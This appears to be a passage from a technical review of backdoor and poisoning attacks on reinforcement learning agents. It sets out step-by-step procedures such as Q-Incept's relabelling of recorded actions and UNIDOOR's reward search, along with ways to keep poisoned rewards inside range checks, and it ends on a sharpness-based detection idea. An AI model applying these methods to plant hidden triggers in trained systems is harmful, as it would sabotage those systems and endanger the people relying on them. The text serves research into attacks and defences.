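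Against UCB-H, a form of Q-learning with a proven regret bound, the cost of LCB-H grows only with the logarithm of training time. In a simulation with ten states and five actions, LCB-H did nearly as well as a similar attack that knew the environment. The general bound for LCB-H is much too loose to predict the size of the cost, though. One of its terms is

$$\frac{307\,SAH^4 \log(2SAT'/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2},$$

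for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T'$ steps in total and a failure probability set by $p$. The simulation had 10 steps per episode and 10 billion steps in all. Its average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so $\Delta_{\min}$ could be at most 0.6, and even then this term alone comes to more than 11 billion changed actions. The proof establishes how the cost grows, and the simulation is better evidence of how large it is.

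*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous actions such as steering angles. Since an agent will almost never hit an exact angle, the attacker accepts any action within a set distance of the target. The amount of tampering needed again grows more slowly than training time for learners with suitable regret bounds, provided that some acceptable policy is better than the worst one. The researchers also tested the attack on PPO and two other deep learning algorithms.

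### Adaptive attacks and the number of states

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies how quickly an attacker who can change only rewards can make a learner adopt a target policy. The victim uses Q-learning and takes a random action some fraction of the time. The attacker knows the environment, sees the victim's table of action values, and can add or subtract at most $\Delta$ from each reward. The attacker tries to minimise the number of steps at which the table does not yet favour the target policy.

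A non-adaptive attack changes the reward based only on the current state, the action and the next state, while an adaptive attack also uses what the agent has learned so far. This resembles the distinction between static and dynamic rewards, but the two don't match exactly. TrojDRL's fixed rewards would be non-adaptive, but so would a table of fake rewards with a different entry for every state, even one that takes future values into account, as Zhang and colleagues' non-adaptive attack does. SleeperNets is closer to an adaptive attack because its rewards change with the agent's returns, but its attacker doesn't need to read the agent's value table.

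In the adaptive attack, the attacker calculates the exact reward that will give the target action the highest value after one update. Suppose the update would otherwise leave the target action with a value of 0.2, the best alternative has a value of 0.8, and the attacker wants a margin of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.9, which Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, the attacker must add 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78 to the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker must add 7.

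The attacker also uses fake rewards to lead the agent to the states the attacker cares about, starting with the farthest. A non-adaptive attacker can't change where it leads the agent, so it has to wait for the agent to reach those states through random exploration. If the agent picks one of two actions at random 10% of the time, it makes any particular move it doesn't prefer with probability 0.05, and three such moves in a row with probability 1 in 8,000.

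Zhang and colleagues proved these limits on the number of steps:

- For the adaptive attack, the number grows polynomially with the number of states in environments such as grid worlds. This requires a large enough $\Delta$ and very few target states, at most about the logarithm of the total.
- For their non-adaptive attack, the proven limit grows exponentially with the number of states.

The second limit is an upper bound for one attack, so it doesn't prove that every non-adaptive attack is slow, but the experiments support that conclusion. On chains of 3 to 12 states, the cost of the best non-adaptive attack the researchers found grew roughly exponentially, while the cost of the adaptive attack grew linearly.

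On a five-state chain, the adaptive attack took an average of 30.4 steps, while the non-adaptive attack took 9,430. The adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the non-adaptive attacker by only 0.2, so adaptivity doesn't explain the whole difference. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. Much of the advantage therefore depends on large changes to rewards, which a range check is most likely to catch.

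### Attacking an unknown learner

Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows almost everything about its victim, whereas *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's rewards and transitions. At each step, the attacker subtracts a penalty from the real reward, proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the target action. If actions are discrete, the penalty is $\Delta$ for any non-target action and zero for the target action.

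The researchers call this the "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because the penalty does not depend on what the agent has learned.

The guarantee in the preprint of *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) assumes that a good learner spends all but a small share of training on actions close to the best ones, but it doesn't require knowledge of the learner itself. If the penalty makes the target policy the best one, the agent mostly follows that policy and the attacker seldom has to apply the penalty. But an attacker who doesn't know the environment can't calculate how large the penalty has to be. In the experiments, a penalty that was too small sometimes had almost no effect.

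The preprint compares this attack with one that adds $\Delta$ to the reward for the target action and subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward for any other, much like a static backdoor reward. With no limit on the total change, both attacks brought the agent about equally close to the target policy, but the second needed a far larger total because it changed the reward at every step. With the same limit on both, the second attack reached it early, and the agent then began to unlearn the target policy from real rewards. A backdoor attacker has less reason to avoid changing the reward for the target action, since the trigger appears in so few steps.

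### A test for which environments resist

Rangi and colleagues found one environment that resists reward attacks that change the rewards only a little in total. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a particular linear environment does. In linear environments, rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features, and tabular environments are a special case.

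The test computes the largest margin by which false rewards can make the target action beat every alternative, without changing the reward for the target action in any state that the target policy visits. If this margin is positive, there is an attack whose cost grows more slowly than $T$. If it is zero or negative, no such attack can be guaranteed to work, even against an ordinary learner with no defences. The reported margin for Rangi and colleagues' example is −0.1, which is the 0.5 for staying in A minus the 0.6 for leaving.

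Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks by training networks to approximate each task as a linear environment. Different training runs gave different approximations, and the test classed some as vulnerable and others as robust. Judged by the policy the agent learned, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable approximations and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. The researchers warn that the classifications of the approximations may not hold for the original tasks.

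## Q-Incept: changing recorded actions when rewards must stay in range

Rangi and colleagues' two-room example shows that an attacker who must keep rewards between 0 and 1 sometimes has to change actions too. In 2025, Rathbun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about backdoors in deep reinforcement learning. Their attack, Q-Incept, keeps every reward within its normal range and rewrites some of the agent's recorded actions. The same three researchers had argued a year earlier, in SleeperNets, that an attacker gains nothing in theory by changing actions.

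### Keeping rewards within bounds

If $R$ is the original reward function and $R'$ is the attacker's version, the constraint is

$$\inf R \le R' \le \sup R.$$

In words, no fake reward can be lower than the lowest natural reward or higher than the highest.

*Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), an early version of the same paper, justifies keeping rewards in range by imagining a victim who checks the range and stops training at the first violation to look for an intruder. The abstract of the 2025 version puts more weight on the failure of earlier attacks once someone enforces the bounds. Routine reward clipping can enforce them even if nobody suspects an attack.

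Q-Incept doesn't require the attacker to know the reward bounds in advance. The attacker tracks the lowest and highest rewards the agent has received so far and keeps altered rewards between them. The altered rewards stay in range because the observed rewards were already in range. However, this leaves the attacker little room to change rewards early in training. In a game where the first point takes a long time, the lowest and highest rewards are both 0 until the agent scores.

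### An example where no allowed reward is large enough

Rathbun and colleagues illustrate the constraint's effect using an environment much like the first counterexample in SleeperNets. The agent begins in a state called "Start", where the target action ends the episode with no reward. The other action leads to a state called "Prosper", where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. Natural rewards are therefore either 0 or 1.

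With $\gamma = 0.99$, the other action is worth

$$0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots = \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99} = 99.$$

Without the limit on rewards, either static or dynamic false rewards can overcome this. A static attacker can set $c = 50$, making the target action worth 50 and the alternative 99 − 50 = 49. A dynamic attacker subtracts the 99 that the agent would earn later, making the target action worth 1 and the alternative 0.

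The constraint changes the static attacker's rewards from +50 for the target action and −50 for the alternative to 1 and 0. The dynamic attacker's reward for the target action is already 1, but its reward of −99 for the alternative becomes 0. Under both attacks, the target action is worth 1 and the alternative 99, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. It also does so at any other discount factor above 1/2.

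The example is extreme because the agent gives up an endless stream of rewards. More generally, bounded rewards can favour the target action by at most $U - L$, where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest natural rewards. A reward-only attack can therefore work in a given state if taking the target action reduces the agent's later return by less than $U - L$. This would explain why all three attacks that Rathbun and colleagues tested did well on Breakout even with bounded rewards, since standing still for a moment usually reduces later return only slightly in that game.

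### Why forcing the target action doesn't help

An attacker might try to solve this problem by forcing the target action, as in the stronger version of TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues model this as a policy that takes the target action with probability $\rho$ and otherwise follows the agent's own policy $\pi$:

$$\pi^+_\rho(a \mid \delta(s)) = \rho\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] + (1-\rho)\,\pi(a \mid \delta(s)).$$

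The values in the example don't depend on $\rho$, because an action is worth the same however often the agent takes it. If the attacker forces the target action, the episode still ends and the agent gets at most 1, whereas after the other action it still goes on to earn 99.

Forcing the target action may even teach the agent to avoid it sooner. Suppose the attacker forces it often enough that the agent takes each action half the time. The triggered state is then worth (1 + 99)/2 = 50, so the target action has an advantage of 1 − 50 = −49 and the other action has an advantage of +49. PPO then makes the target action less likely.

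Rathbun and colleagues conclude that forced actions affect only what the agent explores. They acknowledge that in more complex environments forcing can also change the value of later states, but say that it has no direct effect on whether the target action is the best one. They call the technique "ineffective" in a heading, which is too strong if it is meant to cover every case. Forcing can't make up for rewards that are too small, but BadRL's results on Breakout suggest that it can help if the false rewards already make the target action the best choice and the agent rarely tries it.

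### Giving the target action credit for a good outcome

Q-Incept changes what appears to follow the target action. In the theoretical version, when the agent chooses the target action in a triggered state, the environment carries out the best available action instead. In the example, the agent chooses to end the episode, but it moves to Prosper and gets a reward of 1 for its choice. The target action is now worth 1 + 99 = 100, while the alternative is still worth 99.

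| What the attacker does | Target action | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited static rewards, $c = 50$ | 50 | 49 |
| Unlimited dynamic rewards | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded rewards, actions left alone | 1 | 99 |
| Bounded rewards, target action forced | 1 | 99 |
| Bounded rewards, best action's outcome credited to the target action | 100 | 99 |

*Value of each action in the triggered Start state, with a discount factor of 0.99.*

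The researchers call this "adversarial inception". In practice, their attacker gets a similar effect by editing the record after the episode. It changes the recorded action to the target action at steps where the agent did well, so that the target action gets the credit.

The false association no longer holds after training. Rathbun and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose target action is to turn right. During training, turning right when the trigger is visible seems to keep the car safely on the road, because the car actually went straight. When the trained agent turns right in response to the trigger, the car leaves the road.

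### What the two theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove one theorem about attack success and another about normal play. Both proofs assume, like those in SleeperNets, that triggered states never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the exact action values under the agent's current policy.

According to the attack-success theorem, the target action is the best choice in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows. The target action has the same consequences as the best action, and the attacker never lowers the target action's reward or raises the reward for any other action.

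How much the attacker can add depends on the reward at the previous step. To protect normal play, the attacker has to subtract the expected bonus, discounted, from that earlier reward, which must stay within the bounds too. If $\hat r$ is the previous reward and $r$ is the natural reward at the triggered step, the new reward is

$$\tau = \begin{cases} \min\left[r + \dfrac{\hat r - L}{\gamma},\; U\right] & \text{for the target action} \\[2ex] \max\left[r - \dfrac{U - \hat r}{\gamma},\; L\right] & \text{for any other action.} \end{cases}$$

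Suppose rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the previous reward is 0.5 and the natural reward is 0. The attacker can raise the reward for the target action to at most about 0.505, because it then has to lower the previous reward by 0.99 × 0.505 ≈ 0.5, which brings it to the lower bound of 0.

If the previous reward is 0, the attacker can't lower it, so the target action gets no bonus. If the natural reward at the triggered step is also 0, the attacker can't penalise the other actions either. The target action then only ties with the best alternative, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. Such ties could be common in a game like Breakout, where most steps bring no reward.

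The published proof misses these ties because it leaves out the limits at $U$ and $L$. The target action would always be better than any other by at least $(U-L)/\gamma$ if there were no limits, but once they are included, the argument shows only that it is at least as good.

By the theorem about normal play, a policy is optimal on clean states in the tampered environment if and only if it is optimal in the original. The attacker mainly needs one direction of this result, that an optimal policy found by training in the tampered environment also performs the original task as well as possible.

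The other half needs a condition that the theorem omits. A policy can play perfectly on clean pictures but choose a terrible action, other than the target, whenever the trigger appears. Such a policy is optimal in the original environment, where triggers never occur, but loses return in the tampered one. SleeperNets avoids this problem because its reward corrections stop behaviour in triggered states from affecting the value of clean states.

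### How the practical attack works

The attacker can't look up exact action values, so Q-Incept estimates them by training a separate network on the agent's clean play with DQN. It then scores each step by comparing the estimated value of the agent's action with an average:

$$F(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\hat Q(s',a')\big].$$

The average covers the states and actions that the agent would encounter under its current policy, which the attacker also has to approximate. The attack works as follows:

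1. The agent plays a full episode without interference.
2. The attacker updates the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
3. The attacker picks steps at random, up to the poisoning rate, favouring those with scores far from zero in either direction.
4. At each chosen step, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored picture. If the score is positive, the attacker changes the stored action to the target action.
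5. The attacker sets the reward to the highest value seen if the stored action is now the target action, and to the lowest value seen otherwise.
6. The attacker adjusts the previous reward to compensate, as far as the bounds allow.
7. The agent learns from the edited episode, and the attacker updates the value network.

Suppose the average value is 10. At one step the agent moved up, which was worth 18, so the score is +8. The attacker replaces "up" with the target action in the record and gives it the highest reward. At another step the agent moved left, which was worth 3, so the score is −7. The attacker leaves "left" in the record and gives it the lowest reward. When the trigger is visible, the target action now appears to lead to good outcomes and moving left to bad ones.

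This differs from the theory in two main ways. First, the score compares an action with the average across the whole game, while the theory compares it with the best action in that state. If the agent is in such a strong position that even its worst move is worth 15, every move there gets a positive score. The target action may then score well only because the position is good.

The other difference is that Rathbun and colleagues use the highest and lowest rewards seen, which worked better than the exact rule for $\tau$ and gave similar returns on the normal task. This choice also breaks the ties described above, but the attacker can't always compensate for the changed reward. If the previous reward and the natural reward are both 0, raising the current reward to 1 should lower the previous one to −0.99. The bounds keep it at 0, so the record contains almost one extra point. At a poisoning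 rate of 0.3%, this can happen at no more than three steps in every thousand. Because the bounds can prevent full compensation, the theorems motivate the attack but don't guarantee that it works.

The researchers also had to adapt Q-Incept for agents that learn with DQN, because a step edited early in training can stay in the replay memory but become less useful as the agent's policy changes. In the adapted version, the attacker edited steps after the agent drew them from memory for an update. This gave a success rate of 93% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% in a preliminary test on Q\*bert, but it requires the attacker to interfere with each batch.

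### Results on Frogger, Pacman and CAGE-2

Rathbun and colleagues compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and the version of TrojDRL that forces actions. They restricted all three attacks to the range of rewards seen so far. To make sure the older attacks used the whole range, they set $c = 100$ for TrojDRL and had SleeperNets subtract the full estimated future return.

The target action was to move down in the Atari game Frogger, and to do nothing in Pacman and in the network-defence task CAGE-2. The trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard in the two games and an extra yes-or-no input in CAGE-2. The victims trained with PPO for 10 million steps on Frogger, 40 million on Pacman and 5 million on CAGE-2. Each result averages five training runs with different random seeds.

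| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, forced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger | 0.1% | 89.5% ± 1.2 | 45.9% ± 9.2 | 44.0% ± 10.6 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% ± 0 | 0% ± 0 | 4.4% ± 9.9 |
| Pacman | 0.1% | 60.1% ± 46.1 | 42.7% ± 41.4 | 48.9% ± 30.3 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% ± 0 | 11.3% ± 6.9 | 13.5% ± 4.5 |
| CAGE-2 | 0.5% | 30.6% ± 15.0 | 0% ± 0 | 0% ± 0 |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% ± 15.1 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 5.6% ± 7.7 |
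| CAGE-2 | 1.5% | 100% ± 0 | 0.5% ± 0.9 | 2.2% ± 3.7 |
| CAGE-2 | 2% | 98.6% ± 2.1 | 1.9% ± 3.2 | 5.1% ± 5.0 |

*Attack success rate with bounded rewards, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.*

At the higher poisoning rate, Q-Incept succeeded in every run on both games, while the other attacks mostly failed. On CAGE-2 it needed a poisoning rate of at least 1%. At 1%, its success rate averaged 93% with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is consistent with four perfect runs and one at about 66%.

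The results on Pacman at 0.1% are much less clear. Q-Incept has the highest average success rate, but its results varied too much for five runs to establish which attack is best. Its standard deviation of 46 points suggests that some runs succeeded almost completely and others hardly at all.

On both games, SleeperNets and TrojDRL did worse with more poisoning. On Frogger, for example, SleeperNets fell from 46% to 0% when the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. The researchers don't explain this pattern. It may occur because each extra poisoned step gives the agent more evidence against the target action if the bounded rewards are too small to make that action worthwhile.

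A later experiment suggests that the limit on rewards, rather than the games themselves, caused the older attacks to fail. In their 2026 paper on Daze, Rathbun and colleagues ran both attacks on the same games at the same 0.3% rate. They used $c = 5$ and don't mention restricting rewards. SleeperNets reached 100% on both games, and TrojDRL reached 96% on Frogger and 99% on Pacman. (The row for Q-Incept in that comparison seems to mix results from two poisoning rates, so it is less useful here.)

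Q-Incept did little clear damage to normal play. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, its agents averaged 392 points on Frogger and 583 on Pacman. The Daze paper gives averages of 380 and 629 for clean agents trained for the same number of steps. The difference on Pacman may be due to chance, because the clean agents' scores had a standard deviation of 237 points. On CAGE-2, Q-Incept's agents had an average score of −45 at a rate of 1%, compared with −50 for SleeperNets and −53 for TrojDRL.

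### Testing the attack without rewritten actions

Q-Incept also chooses its steps more carefully than the other attacks, so the comparison doesn't prove that rewriting actions made the difference. To test whether it did, Rathbun and colleagues ran a version on CAGE-2 that chose steps and set rewards in the same way but didn't change the recorded actions. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this version's success rate never rose above 5%, compared with 93% for the full attack.

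Rewriting actions gives the target action credit for good outcomes and supplies more examples of it. The extra examples could matter a great deal on CAGE-2, because the agent has many actions to choose from and a competent agent would rarely do nothing, which is always a poor choice.

TrojDRL's result helps separate these effects. Its forced actions also supplied examples of the target action, but with their real consequences. It succeeded only 6% of the time at the same poisoning rate, so examples alone don't seem to be enough. TrojDRL also differs from Q-Incept in how it chooses steps and when it inserts the trigger, so a cleaner test would change the recorded action to the target action at randomly chosen steps.

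Q-Incept relies heavily on rewriting recorded actions. It usually rewrites the action in half of the poisoned steps, but on CAGE-2 that share rose to 87%. A poisoning rate of 1% there adds up to roughly 24,000 to 42,000 false actions over 5 million steps. The researchers suggest that good and bad actions differed more in value on CAGE-2, and that the agent increasingly chose the good ones as it learned. Each good choice gave the attacker another outcome to credit to the target action.

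The attack also depends on how quickly the attacker can learn the action values. The attacker poisoned nothing during the first 6.7% of training on the Atari games and the first 4% on CAGE-2, because its estimates would have been close to random. On Highway Merge, where training is short, replacing the attacker's network with one trained in advance raised the success rate from 62% to 93%.

Training this extra network slows the simulation by about 30% compared with SleeperNets, so a run of 15 million steps on Q\*bert would take about 5.7 hours instead of 4. The researchers expect that training the two networks in parallel would reduce the delay.

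### What changed after SleeperNets

In the appendix to SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that attacks which change actions "offer no theoretical benefits to the attacker". They had just proved that an attacker could succeed by changing only observations and rewards.

That proof assumes the attacker can set rewards of any size. The attacker has to cancel everything the agent could earn later, which in the Prosper example means setting a reward of −99. Q-Incept's attacker can't set rewards below 0, and within that limit no reward-only attack can make the target action the best choice in the example. The 2024 proof is valid under its assumption, but it doesn't apply to a victim who clips rewards or checks their range.

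The 2024 paper also criticised forced actions, and the later work agrees that forcing doesn't make the target action more valuable. The benefit comes from changing the recorded actions.

Other researchers don't necessarily count Q-Incept as an attack that changes actions. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), which tests a defence for software that controls mobile networks, groups it with attacks by a "weak" attacker because the environment always executes the agent's chosen action. Its version of Q-Incept adds invented steps to the replay memory instead of relabelling real ones. The results may not apply to the original attack, because an invented step can pair the target action with a high reward without including the real consequences of a better action.

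A Q-Incept attacker must be able to read the agent's rewards to learn which actions turned out well. The attack also compares the values of a fixed list of actions, which isn't possible when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces. Rathbun and colleagues left Q-Incept out of their 2026 tests of attacks on simulated robots because adapting it to continuous actions would have been a separate research project.

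## Continuous control: when the target action almost never occurs by chance

Robots whose joints accept any torque between −1 and 1 are difficult for reward-only attackers as well as for Q-Incept. A reward-only attacker can reward the target action only when the agent happens to take it, which a random player does a quarter of the time in Breakout. On a robot, the attacker has to reward any torque close to the target, and even those torques may be very rare.

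Some researchers treat changing actions as necessary in continuous control mainly because the agent almost never takes the target action by chance. This argument is about which actions the agent tries during training, so it doesn't conflict with the proof that forcing an action leaves its value unchanged.

### How rare a hit is

Suppose the attacker accepts any torque within 0.05 of the target. That window is 0.1 wide on a scale 2 wide, so a uniformly random torque falls inside it 5% of the time. A robot with three joints has to hit all three windows at once, which happens with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If the attacker poisons 4,000 of a million steps (0.4%), the expected number of hits is 0.5, and the chance of no hits is 61%.

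This calculation checks each joint separately, which amounts to measuring the largest error in any joint (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Rathbun and colleagues use that measure for Daze. UNIDOOR instead uses straight-line distance (the $\ell_2$ norm), with a tolerance of 0.05 in its experiments. If each of three torques is off by 0.04, the largest error is 0.04, but the straight-line distance is $0.04\sqrt{3} \approx 0.069$. The action is a hit by the first measure and a miss by the second, so the same tolerance is stricter under UNIDOOR's rule:

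| Joints | Chance of a hit, largest error | Expected hits in 4,000 steps | Chance of a hit, straight-line distance | Expected hits in 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 200 | 5% | 200 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10 | 0.20% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.5 | 0.0065% | 0.26 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 0.00006 | 1 in 790 million | 0.000005 |

*Chance that a uniformly random action lands within 0.05 of a target well inside the range.*

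Real agents don't act uniformly at random. A competent agent concentrates on useful actions, so it may try a harmful target even less often.

Targets at the edge of the range can be easier to hit. In UNIDOOR's robot tests, the target was full torque in the same direction on every joint. PPO usually draws each torque from a bell curve, and many implementations cut off values beyond the limits. If the curve is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of draws for one joint exceed the limit of 1 and are set to exactly 1. Three joints would then all reach full torque about 0.4% of the time, or about 16 times in 4,000 steps instead of less than once. This only helps if the attacker compares the target with the action after the cut-off.

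### Why penalties don't lead the agent to the target

A static attacker also penalises every action except the target, which works well when there are only four actions. In continuous control, ruling out one torque still leaves the agent infinitely many others to choose from.

For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, an action $a$ with advantage $A$ pushes the mean in proportion to

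$$A\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the target is 1, the mean is 0 and $\sigma = 0.5$. A rewarded example at the target, with an advantage of +1, pushes the mean towards 1 with a strength of 4. A penalised torque of 0.2, with an advantage of −1, pushes the mean away from both 0.2 and the target with a strength of 0.8. The second push fades once the critic learns to expect the penalty, as it can with TrojDRL's weak attacker.

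The argument is weaker if the attacker gives partial credit. Under Xu and Singh's distance-based penalty, for example, a torque of 0.6 earns more than one of 0.2 when the target is 1. The agent can then move towards the target before it has ever hit it. TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR all use all-or-nothing rules, so we can't tell from tests of these attacks whether graded rewards would make changed actions unnecessary.

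Daze is another partial exception. It changes which actions the environment executes, but it never supplies an example of the target action. When the agent's action is close enough to the target, the simulator replaces it with an action like the one the agent would have chosen without the trigger. Obeying the trigger therefore has no downside for the agent and spares it the random actions.

Rathbun and colleagues report that Daze matches or beats earlier attacks on continuous tasks. They also triggered one of its backdoors on a physical wheeled robot, which accelerated into another robot at a crossing. They define success on continuous tasks by the average distance from the target action, so their results aren't directly comparable with hit rates. In their theory, the attacker chooses the tolerance, which is how close an action must be to the target to count as a hit. With a tolerance of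 0.5 in each joint, a random three-joint action would hit an interior target 12.5% of the time.

### UNIDOOR: adjusting the reward to the agent's progress

UNIDOOR first tested fixed rewards on 38 backdoor tasks, each pairing one or more triggers with target actions. Larger fake rewards made the backdoor more successful but reduced benign return, and the right size depended on the task. UNIDOOR's attacker therefore searches for a suitable reward while the agent trains.

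This reward rule is neither static nor dynamic, because the size of the reward depends on how well the agent is learning the two tasks.

The attacker first waits, because a backdoor is usually simpler to learn than the real task and can dominate early training. The attacker then tracks running averages of benign return and attack success, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring attack success requires live access to training, because the attacker has to insert the trigger and watch how the agent responds.

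The attacker compares both averages with a rough schedule. In the experiments, benign return should reach 0.97 three quarters of the way through training, and attack success should reach 0.97 by the halfway point. The search has two phases:

1. If the agent is on schedule at its real task but behind on the backdoor, the attacker raises the fake reward by a fixed amount. The attacker also raises the upper limit of the search.
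2. Once attack success levels off, the attacker narrows the search. If benign return is behind schedule and falling, the current reward becomes the new upper limit. If attack success is behind and falling, it becomes the new lower limit. Either way, the next reward is halfway between the limits.

For example, suppose the lower limit is 1 and the current reward is 6. If benign return drops, the upper limit becomes 6 and the reward falls to 4, because the attacker rounds the midpoint, 3.5, up. If attack success then drops, the lower limit becomes 4 and the reward rises to 5.

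At regular intervals, the attacker also replaces the action at a poisoned step with the target action. In continuous tasks, the attacker adds random noise of up to 0.025 to each part of the action. Other poisoned steps keep the agent's own action, so the agent also sees examples that earn a penalty. The published procedure rewrites the action in the stored step, but the researchers say an attacker between the agent and the environment could force the target action instead.

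### What happened without changed actions

UNIDOOR tests the attack with and without changed actions in three groups of tasks. The first, Gym, has four tasks with discrete actions and two with continuous ones. The second has two multi-agent games with continuous actions, and the third has the simulated robots Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah.

| Tasks | Full attack | Without changed actions | Without the adjusted reward |
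|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 85.5% / 97.5% | 84.3% / 95.3% | 40.2% / 98.6% |
| Multi-agent games | 53.3% / 94.4% | 9.5% / 100% | 2.9% / 99.4% |
| Simulated robots | 88.8% / 89.7% | 42.1% / 77.8% | 1.1% / 98.6% |

*Attack success rate / benign return, rescaled so that 100% is the task's upper reference score.*

Changing actions made almost no difference in the mostly discrete Gym tasks, but it more than doubled the success rate on the robots and raised it more than fivefold in the multi-agent games. We would expect this pattern if changing actions helps most when the target action rarely occurs by chance. The agents in the multi-agent games also used algorithms that output a single action and explore by adding noise to it, so they may have been even less likely to find a target action far from that output.

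However, the attack still succeeded 42% of the time on the robots without changing any actions, so it is too strong to call such changes "necessary". Targets at the edge of the action range and frequent poisoning may have helped. In a separate test on Gym, the researchers poisoned 1.6% to 6.3% of steps, far more than in most other studies.

Benign return on the robots also fell, from 90% to 78%, when the attacker did not change actions. This is possibly because the attacker kept raising the fake reward to make up for weak attack success, which distorted the robots' normal behavior.

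Removing the adjusted reward lowered the attack's success rate more than removing the changed actions did. Without the adjusted reward, the attack on the robots succeeded only 1% of the time. The attacker still supplied examples of the target action, but the reward attached to them was too small for them to be of much use.

### UNIDOOR against fixed rewards

UNIDOOR also compares its reward rule with those from TrojDRL and BadRL. It uses only the reward rules from these attacks, including BadRL's very small reward for the target action, so the results don't reflect BadRL's tuned trigger or its choice of damaging states.

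| Task | UNIDOOR | TrojDRL's rewards | BadRL's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 84.6% / 81.9% | 99.5% / 44.2% | 11.0% / 98.0% |
| Reacher | 98.5% / 99.1% | 99.5% / 95.0% | 1.1% / 100% |
| Half Cheetah | 97.0% / 84.4% | 95.2% / 65.8% | 0% / 97.1% |
| Average of 13 settings | 85.0% / 93.9% | 57.6% / 90.8% | 29.8% / 98.4% |

*Attack success rate / benign return for agents with a single backdoor, averaged over three training runs. The 13 settings include the Gym tasks and multi-agent games.*

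On Hopper, TrojDRL's fixed rewards gave a higher success rate than UNIDOOR, but the agent lost more than half its normal performance. In the multi-agent games, the same rewards of +1 and −1 succeeded only 3% to 17% of the time. A likely reason is that the robot tasks rescale their natural rewards and the games don't, so a reward of 1 can be large in one setting and negligible in the other.

### TooBadRL: forcing the target action

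*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also overrides the agent's choice at regular intervals, but its attacker forces the target action instead of rewriting the record. The attacker replaces the reward whenever the action is close enough to the target and otherwise leaves it alone. One suggested replacement is the highest reward seen before the attack began, which would pass a range check.

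The attack's main purpose is to find a better trigger. The attacker waits until a statistical test no longer detects improvement in the agent's normal performance, then identifies the input that most influences the agent's actions. Next, the attacker searches for whichever value of that input brings the agent's action closest to the target. This search needs gradients from the policy network, although Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the network's structure.

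With PPO, TooBadRL reached 98% success on Hopper, compared with 61% for UNIDOOR, and kept more of the agent's normal performance. The two attacks were within about one percentage point of each other on Reacher and Half Cheetah. The experiments vary the trigger's timing, position and value, so they don't show how much the forced actions contributed.

### Four attacks, all with changed actions

In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues studied how backdoors interact with techniques that help a network keep learning over long training, such as limiting the size of its weights or resetting inactive neurons. They ran 14,664 cases covering nine tasks, 47 backdoors and four attacks, and added changed actions to every attack. They limited poisoning to 0.4% of steps and counted an action as a hit if it was within 0.1 of the target on Bipedal Walker, a two-legged walking task, or within 0.05 on the other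 tasks.

| Tasks | UNIDOOR | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 80.1% / 99.6% | 67.3% / 99.7% | 70.5% / 93.5% | 61.3% / 95.6% |
| Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker | 83.4% / 90.8% | 54.3% / 97.2% | 62.0% / 99.1% | 43.5% / 98.8% |
| Simulated robots | 88.8% / 89.7% | 97.4% / 72.0% | 49.3% / 86.0% | 2.5% / 99.2% |

*Attack success rate / benign return when the attacker poisons training from the start and the victim uses none of the extra techniques.*

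A second table in the paper, which should cover the same runs, gives SleeperNets' success rate on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker as 46%. The researchers fixed SleeperNets' settings at $c = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so it subtracted only half of the estimated future return.

BadRL succeeded only 2.5% of the time on the robots even when it supplied the target action, which again suggests that the size of the reward matters as well as the number of examples. All four attacks also did much worse on the robots when the attacker started with a fully trained agent, and their average success rate fell from 60% to 18%. Ma and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of adding a new behavior to a network that has already learned its task.

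### Sharpness as a sign of poisoning

The same study found a possible way to detect poisoning without inspecting actions or rewards. A network's loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and it depends on all the network's weights. If the loss is a landscape whose height varies with the weights, sharpness describes how steeply the ground curves around the current position. Ma and colleagues define it as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At the bottom of a valley, moving the weights a distance $d$ in the most curved direction raises the loss by about

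$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max} d^2.$$

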